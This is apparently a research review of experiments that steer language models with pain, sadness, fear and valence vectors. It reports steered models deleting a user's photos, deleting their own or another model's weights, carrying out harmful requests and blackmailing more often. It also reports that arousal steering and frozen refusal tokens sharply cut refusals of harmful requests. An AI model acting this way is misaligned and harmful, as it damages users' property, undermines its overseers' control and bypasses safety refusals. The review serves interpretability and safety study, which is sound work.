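*The Pain Axis* concludes that "statistical correlations between words alone" can't account for the gap, the ranking and the agreement between S1 and S2. The evidence supports this only for averages of static word vectors. Richer statistics about which words occur together might do better. For instance, "You're worthless" and "I'm worthless" appear near different words, but averaging the vectors of single words discards most of that information.

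Barenholtz also predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Averaged word vectors trained on Wikipedia explained 61% of the variance in latitude and 66% in longitude. Static vectors for the places themselves, from the same source, explained 79% of each, about as much as the activations of Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The place vectors have an advantage because someone has already determined which place each name refers to. Even so, much of the word vectors' shortfall came from averaging, and static vectors could make up for it. Llama-2-7B's activations still explained more, at 89% for latitude and 90% for longitude.

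The reply rules out the simplest version of the vocabulary explanation for the conversation results, but it doesn't restore the evidential value of the results that embeddings do reproduce. One would expect word associations to produce a high AUC on the core sentences, a low score for painless injuries and a moderate overlap with fear, whatever else the model represents. Barenholtz claims only that these tests can't show a representation of pain, not that language models lack one. He also doesn't dispute the conversation results in his paper, so the two sides disagree less on this point than the exchange suggests.

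### Vocabulary and changes in behaviour

Static embeddings produce no text, so they can't serve as a control for steering, but vocabulary may still explain some of its effects. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose that emotion directions change behaviour partly by making particular words more or less likely, a mechanism they call lexical mediation.

One study derived valence and arousal axes from emotion vectors and used them to steer Llama 3.1 8B. Raising arousal at a moderate strength reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%. Arousal has no obvious connection to refusal, but refusals have very predictable wording. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of them and in none of the compliant answers. At the same strength, the probability that the answer would begin with a typical refusal token fell from 89.6% to 65.4%. Because the model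 continues from the words it has already produced, a small change at the start can determine the whole answer.

To test this, Sun and colleagues took 21 tokens typical of refusing or complying and froze the scores that determine their probabilities at the values from the first step of the answer. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing 21 random tokens made no difference. So refusing depends on these tokens, but it is less certain that steering works only through them. With the tokens frozen, steering towards lower arousal still raised refusals from 26% to 44%, a bigger increase than without freezing (86.5% to 90%). The frozen values may already include the effect of steering on the first word, so the experiment can't separate steering's effect through these tokens from any other effect. Sun and colleagues mention planning and attention as other possible mechanisms.

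A model that writes about worthlessness when steered with the pain direction may likewise be doing little more than continuing from words that the direction made likely. Results from behavioural tests are harder to explain this way if the possible answers contain no emotional words, as when a model chooses between two buttons with arbitrary names.

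## Testing the direction by steering

Scoring new text along a direction can't establish whether the model uses that direction, so researchers test this by steering. If steering with a pain vector changes the model's behaviour, that alone is weak evidence that the effect is specific to pain. A large enough vector in any direction disturbs the computation, and a pain vector may also act through whatever pain shares with sadness or fear.

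### Three comparisons at the same length

A causal test of specificity therefore needs three comparisons. Runs without steering show the model's baseline behaviour. Steering with random vectors shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the activations at all. Steering with vectors for related emotions, built the same way, shows how much comes from content those emotions share with the target emotion. All the vectors need the same norm (length), because a longer vector usually changes behaviour more.

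In a space with 5,000 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{5000} = 0.014$ with any given direction. It adds almost nothing along the directions a model uses for emotions, so it controls for the effect of disturbing the activations but hardly at all for the effect of adding emotional content. Random vectors also differ widely in their effects, so a few are not enough. A vector with no special effect has a 1 in 11 chance of having a larger effect than all of ten random vectors, and a 1 in 101 chance with a hundred.

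Vectors of the same length can affect a model's output by different amounts, so Ferrara rescaled each random vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities as much on average as the pain vector did. The rescaled vectors were between 0.94 and 1.31 times as long as the pain vector.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with 35 emotion vectors while it chose between activities, and expressed its preferences as Elo ratings, a scale from chess. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points and "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the standard Elo formula, an activity that normally wins half its comparisons would win 77% of them with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at r = 0.85 with how closely each emotion's score had tracked preference without steering. If they had tested only the "blissful"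 vector, an effect of general pleasantness would have seemed specific to bliss.

The same study tested whether the model would blackmail someone. Steering with "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering with "calm" made it less common. Those two emotions differ in both pleasantness and intensity, so comparing them can't show whether the effect is specific to desperation. Steering with "afraid" or "sad" at the same strength would be a closer comparison.

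*The Pain Axis* uses all three comparisons, but it subtracts related emotions only from the pain vector. This removes some of the unpleasantness from the pain vector but not from the comparison vectors, so a difference in behaviour could come from the different baselines as well as from the emotions.

### Layer, dose and coherence

The layer that best separates pain texts from controls is usually a poor place to steer. In the pain study it lies so late that the vector is only about a tenth as long as the residual stream, and the model has few layers left in which to respond. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg add the vector earlier, at a layer where the ratio is about 0.6. Ferrara uses this ratio as the definition of dose:

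$$\rho = \frac{\|c\,v\|}{\bar{h}}$$

where $v$ is the vector, $c$ the coefficient that multiplies it, and $\bar{h}$ the average length of the residual stream at that layer.

In Qwen 2.5 32B, the researchers take the vector from block 61 of 64 and add it after block 38. The model may represent pain differently at the two depths, in which case the added vector means something other than what they measured. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) avoids this problem by building and adding its vector at the middle layer.

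To find a workable steering strength, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg steered all 25 models on 50 prompts about neutral events, such as putting an object in a drawer, each ending in "I feel:". At a coefficient of 0.5, the models wrote about being trapped or suffocating. At middle strengths they called themselves worthless or a failure, and at 3 most of them produced repetition or nonsense. Every model went through these stages in the same order, but some became incoherent at 1 and others only at 2 or 3.

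This progression shows that the vector affects the text, but the study doesn't give a matching progression for sadness. Ferrara made that comparison on a small scale, using ten prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. The pain vector produced words of self-blame in 3, 9 and 10 of the 10 completions at doses of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The sadness vector also produced them but needed a higher dose, reaching 6 completions at 0.9. The fear vector and a random vector never did so in more than 1 completion.

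Researchers also have to check that the steered model can still answer ordinary questions. The pain study asked the 32B model 100 factual questions twice in each condition. The model got 138 of 200 answers right with the pain vector, 137 without steering and 138 with a random vector. On 130 easy questions with two options, it answered 99.6% correctly while steered.

The 72B model's accuracy on those easy questions fell from 100% to 76.5%, as if it were guessing on almost half of them. If it guessed as often when choosing between a harmful and a harmless option, guessing alone would make it pick the harmful one about 24% of the time. The researchers also calibrated its steering coefficient at layer 60 but ran the experiment at layer 46. The 72B results therefore deserve much less weight than the 32B results.

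### The two-button task

The main behavioural test in *The Pain Axis* draws on research on animals that give themselves painkillers. A system prompt tells the model that it has two buttons with arbitrary names, such as "guitar" and "piano", and describes what each one does. The model talks with a user in one of 101 scenarios and, after each message, must answer with exactly one button name. In the first version, the prompt described one button as relieving the model's pain, often while harming someone, and the other usually as flipping a switch connected to nothing.

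The researchers used instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each on 1,684 examples to stop it from replying that an AI feels no pain, because the larger models otherwise rarely engaged with the task. The examples did not contain the words "button" or "pain".

Later controls included the harm but no promise of relief. The table shows the percentage of first choices that went to the first option, averaged over both button orders. Most cells are based on 404 choices, and all rows are for the 32B model unless marked otherwise.

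| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| The same, 72B model | 0 | 11 | 22 | 54 | 51 |
| Delete another model's weights or do nothing | 0 | 21 | 10 | 44 | 58 |
| Delete its own weights or do nothing | 5 | 21 | 9 | 58 | 75 |
| Make its next answer worse or do nothing | 0 | 4 | 11 | 14 | 21 |
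| Carry out a harmful request or decline | 9 | 41 | 34 | 58 | 60 |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |
| Delete the user's photos or their spam | 0 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 94 |
| Send a false answer or an accurate one | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agree with a false claim or correct it | 0 | 11 | 15 | 13 | 3 |
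| Give a low-effort answer or a thorough one | 3 | 10 | 14 | 5 | 15 |
| End the conversation or continue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

In seven of the eight destructive choices for the 32B model, the fear vector has no more effect than the random vectors. Steering with an unpleasant emotion of the same strength is therefore not enough to reproduce the effect of pain steering.

Sadness is much closer to pain in its effect. When the alternative is to do nothing, steering with sadness raises the rate of destructive choices most of the way to the rate under pain, and in the 72B model the two rates are about equal. But when the alternative is to turn on a lamp, the sadness-steered model deletes the photos 10% of the time, compared with 83% for the pain-steered model.

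#### Button order and dose

Averaging over both orders can hide a strong preference for one position. A model that always pressed the first button would choose the harmful one 50% of the time. Ferrara found a similar pattern in the 32B model without the fine-tuning. When the relief button also deleted the user's photos, the pain-steered model pressed it in 92% of trials if the prompt described it first and in 16% if it came second.

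The order of the options also matters in the pain study. The 32B model chose deleting the photos over doing nothing in 95% of trials when deletion came first. Since the average is 75%, the rate must have been about 55% when deletion came second. At 1.5 times the coefficient, the model chose deletion in 40% of trials when it came first and 71% when it came second, so the preference for the first option reversed. At half the coefficient, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. The effects in the table therefore occur only in a narrow range of coefficients around the one the researchers used.

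Position can't explain the highest rates, however. If the average over two orders is 83%, the rate in each order must be at least 66%, and an average of 94% requires at least 88%. The pain results against the lamp and the spam folder must be above 50% in both orders. The 59% for sadness against doing nothing may not be, because the rate in one order could be as low as 18%.

### Whether sadness acts like a weaker dose of pain

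Tagliabue, Dung and Berg compared the emotions across ten choices and found that the profile for sadness is a rescaled copy of the one for pain. After they matched the profiles for overall size, sadness typically differed from pain by 7.7 percentage points, while fear differed by 33. Pain and sadness may therefore act through one shared direction, with the pain vector pushing harder along it.

The three choices between deleting photos or weights and doing nothing fit this idea, since steering with sadness raises the deletion rate in each 76% to 79% as much as steering with pain does. The lamp comparisons, which the researchers built later and outside the set of ten, fit badly. At the same ratio, the model steered with sadness would delete the photos in about 64% of trials in the lamp comparison, but it does so in 10%.

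That mismatch doesn't rule out a single shared direction, because behaviour need not rise in proportion to steering strength. The pain vector has little effect at half strength and a large effect at full strength, so slightly weaker steering could fall below the threshold for one choice but not another. But replacing "do nothing" with the lamp lowers the deletion rate under sadness from 59% to 10% and raises it under pain from 75% to 83%. For a single shared direction to produce this, deletions would have to start at a higher strength when the alternative is the lamp, and then rise more steeply than they do when the alternative is "do nothing".

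Ferrara repeated the photo choices with and without the original fine-tuning, which allows a better test. The numbers are again percentages of trials in which the model deleted the photos.

| Model | Sadness, or do nothing | Pain, or do nothing | Random, or lamp | Sadness, or lamp | Pain, or lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.1 | 50.0 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 44.6 | 46.8 | 15.3 | 7.2 | 29.5 |
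| Qwen 2.5 32B | 55.9 | 56.2 | 22.5 | 29.2 | 80.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuned | 62.1 | 73.3 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 83.4 |

In the 32B model without fine-tuning, the sadness and pain vectors have practically the same effect when the alternative is to do nothing, but differ by 51 points when the alternative is the lamp. If the first comparison measures the strength of each vector, the two were equally strong here, so strength can't explain the gap. However, both rates in the first comparison are near 50%, where a preference for one position could make two different vectors look alike.

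A more conclusive test would be to raise the dose of sadness until it matched pain in each button order, or lower the dose of pain, and then repeat the lamp comparison. If a shared direction is responsible, it is probably not the pain direction, because the sadness vector's cosine of 0.38 with pain means it contains only about 0.4 of a full dose of pain, and even half a dose hardly changes the choices.

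When the alternative was doing nothing, the pain-steered model also chose the lamp less often than the unsteered model did. Pain and sadness may therefore both make the model more likely to choose the harmful action, and part of what is specific to pain may be that it makes the model less likely to choose the harmless one. Measuring how often the sadness-steered model chooses the lamp over doing nothing would help separate these two effects.

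The pain vector's negative weight on fear could also contribute. Adding the vector may reduce some of what is specific to fear, including caution about consequences, whereas the sadness vector did not have fear subtracted from it. Steering with the negative of the fear vector would test this.

### A hundred more random vectors

For the buttons that promised relief with a drawback, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg first compared the pain vector with a pool of ten random vectors. In the 32B model, the pain vector scored higher than the pool on all five buttons, by 6 to 39 points, with p-values from 0.019 down to 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Because those p-values treat the scenarios as the sample, they show that the pain vector differs from the average of those ten vectors, but not that it is unusual among vectors of its length.

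A further run compared the pain vector with 100 random vectors, and the result depended on the buttons. On the five buttons that promised relief, the model chose the harmful option in 44% of trials when steered with the pain vector and 22% with the median random vector. Of the 100 random vectors, 22 equalled or exceeded the pain vector's rate. Treating the pain vector as one more random draw gives a p-value of 23/101, or 0.23, so this result is compatible with pain having no special effect.

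Among those five, pain ranked above 95 random vectors when the tradeoff was losing the user's photos. When the tradeoff was a worse answer, pain was close to the median, at 26.5% compared with 24.4%.

The results were much clearer for the buttons that didn't promise relief. In four such comparisons, including both lamp choices and the spam folder, the pain vector produced the harmful choice in 76% to 94% of trials, while the typical random vector did so in 5% to 21%. At most 5 of the 100 random vectors matched pain in any of the four comparisons, so by the same calculation each p-value is at most 6/101, or 0.06. A few random vectors had the same effect as pain, which also suggests that the behaviour has more than one cause inside the model.

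### What the steered model responds to

Animals in pain work to end it, so the original task was meant to test whether the model would accept harm in exchange for relief. The controls suggest that steering toward pain did not make the model seek relief. When relief was free and the alternative did nothing, the unsteered 32B model pressed the relief button in 86% of trials, the randomly steered model in 81% and the pain-steered model in only 56%. It also deleted the photos more often when the button offered nothing (75%) than when it offered relief from pain (55%).

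Whether a model presses a button again depends on whether it is still being steered, whatever the vector stands for. On the harmful buttons, the two larger models pressed the same button again in 24% to 72% of trials if the first press had ended the steering, and in 88% to 97% if it had not. This early result looked like relief-seeking, but the gap also appeared with random vectors, at 52 percentage points in the 32B model compared with 58 for pain.

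*Steering, Not Relief-Seeking* (Allchin, Allchin and Allchin, 2026) replicated and extended the two-button task, and *The Pain Axis* cites it as reaching the same conclusion. The replication has not been peer-reviewed. Ferrara's trials also support that conclusion. With the pain vector added, the 32B model without fine-tuning chose free relief 34% of the time, down from 64%.

In another control, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg asked the model which button would be "better" to press and which "worse". The unsteered model always named the harmless button as better and the harmful one as worse. Under the pain vector, the 32B model named the harmful button in reply to both questions on 52% of prompts, but it never named the harmful one as better and the harmless one as worse. They therefore do not interpret the choices as a preference for harm.

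The vector may instead make the model pick whichever description is most related to pain. Deleting a family's photos is a painful loss, and a lamp has nothing to do with pain. A button that plays a recording of a funeral would help test this, because it involves loss without harming anyone. If the pain-steered model chose that button over the lamp about as often as it deletes the photos, the vector would be steering it toward painful content, and only incidentally toward harm.

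#### The direction in ordinary use

Steering may push the model further than any ordinary text does. In 140 conversations in which a user gaslights, insults or dismisses the model, the pain score rose without an added vector, but the 32B model never chose the button that only deletes the photos in 560 first choices. Deleting the photos is an extreme option, so milder harms might give a different result, but this result leaves open whether the direction affects choices at the levels it normally reaches.

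In the opposite experiment, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg removed the direction by changing the models' weights so that the models could no longer write along it, then gave them 100 hostile conversations. Nothing noticeable changed in 24 of the 25 models. The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which began to treat some hostile messages as jokes. It did so in 17 of 100 replies with S2 pain removed and in 26 with both pain directions removed, but in none with fear, negative emotion or a random direction removed. The comparison is well designed, but a result in one small model out of 25 is weak evidence that models rely on the direction. The other 24 showed no distress in these conversations before the change, so there was little distress for the removal to reduce.

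### A direction that a model does try to remove

Berg and Kaiser steered with a general valence vector, and their results look more like those from animals. Berg also co-wrote the pain study. The vector is the average activation on short first-person passages about contentment, absorption in work, relief and serenity, minus the average on passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread. Subtracting it steers the model towards the negative states.

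In one experiment, OLMo 2 32B, an open model, wrote some text while being steered. It then received two tools, one that applied an unexplained "adjustment" to its next response and one that cleared the adjustment. The model cleared the adjustment on about 35% of turns under full negative steering and about 21% at half strength, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under random vectors. It rarely applied positive steering to itself, and not significantly more often than when it had experienced no steering.

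Tagliabue, Dung and Berg report a different result for the pain vector under the same procedure. OLMo cleared it on 2% to 5% of turns, compared with 7% to 9% for random vectors. The valence figures come from separate runs, which limits the comparison between pain and valence. Still, subtraction could explain the difference if it removed the part of pain that motivates escape.

A second experiment tested whether steering affects choices the model makes after the steering ends. The model first wrote passages, without steering, about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then ran the same text through the model again, adding the valence vector only at the passages about one zone. They turned steering off before asking the model to choose where to continue. The text was identical in every condition, so any effect had to come through the stored activations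 that later tokens attend to.

They measured the preference for the steered zone $S$ over the unsteered zone $U$ as

$$m = \log p_S - \log p_U$$

and took the difference between the steered and unsteered runs. More positive steering made the zone more attractive in five of seven models, with no robust effect in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it. The pain-steered Qwen, by contrast, tended to name the harmful button whether the question was which was better or which was worse. Valence steering thus behaves more like a change in preference, though part of the difference may arise because the pain vector was still active when the model answered.

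As controls, Berg and Kaiser used random vectors and three vectors for unrelated contrasts: indoor and outdoor, large and small, fast and slow. The contrast vectors are the better control because they represent meaningful concepts. They had smaller effects than the tested vector in the five models, which rules out the possibility that any meaningful vector would have the same effect. But the experiment had no separate vectors for distress, dread or weariness, so it can't show whether one negative emotion accounts for the effect. Berg and Kaiser leave that question to later work.

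### Whether a model can name the injected emotion

If a model reported pain under the pain vector and sadness under the sadness vector, that would be direct evidence that it distinguishes the two. Ferrara looked for such reports in Llama-3.1-8B, the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen 2.5, and fine-tuned versions of the Qwen models. Ferrara applied the vector while the model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, the model had to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, and nothing.

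Steering also changes the model's answer, so its report of its state could be based on its own gloomy words. Ferrara therefore asked each question twice, once with the steered activations in place and once with the same text but no steering. Only the amount by which the first result exceeded the second counts as a report of the internal state. The other comparisons were runs without steering, random vectors that caused the same amount of disturbance, and sadness and fear vectors of the same length as the pain vector.

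The 7B and 8B models gave 52,920 reports, covering 108 combinations of emotion, model, wording and dose. In 106 of these combinations, the model never named the injected emotion unless the text alone had already led it to that answer. The 32B model did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials with the pain vector.

One objection is that the steering was no longer active when the models read the question and wrote their reports. When Ferrara kept it on throughout, at about the dose used in the button task, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher dose, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports. But it also named pain in 38.3% of cases when judging the tone of a neutral passage written by someone else, so the vector affected what the model said about emotion in general.

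In 6 of 20 combinations for sadness and fear, the steered model named the injected emotion more often for itself than for the neutral passage, by 2 to 30 points. For pain, this happened only once, by 2.2 points in one model.

In the button task, the 32B model without fine-tuning named pain in none of 1,212 reports after pain steering, including 373 that followed a harmful choice. A model's reports therefore can't yet serve as a test of specificity. The missing reports don't show that the models confuse pain with sadness, because a probe can distinguish the two vectors from the activations just before the report, and the models learned to name them after training.

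Ferrara also gave the steered answers to an unsteered copy of the model, as if someone else had written them. At the higher dose, the copy labelled 15% to 79% of the pain-steered answers as pain, depending on the model. In three of the five versions, though, it labelled more of them as sadness than as pain (73% versus 25% in the 7B Qwen model). The pain vector's effect on the written answers is therefore harder to distinguish from sadness than its effect on the choice between the photos and the lamp.
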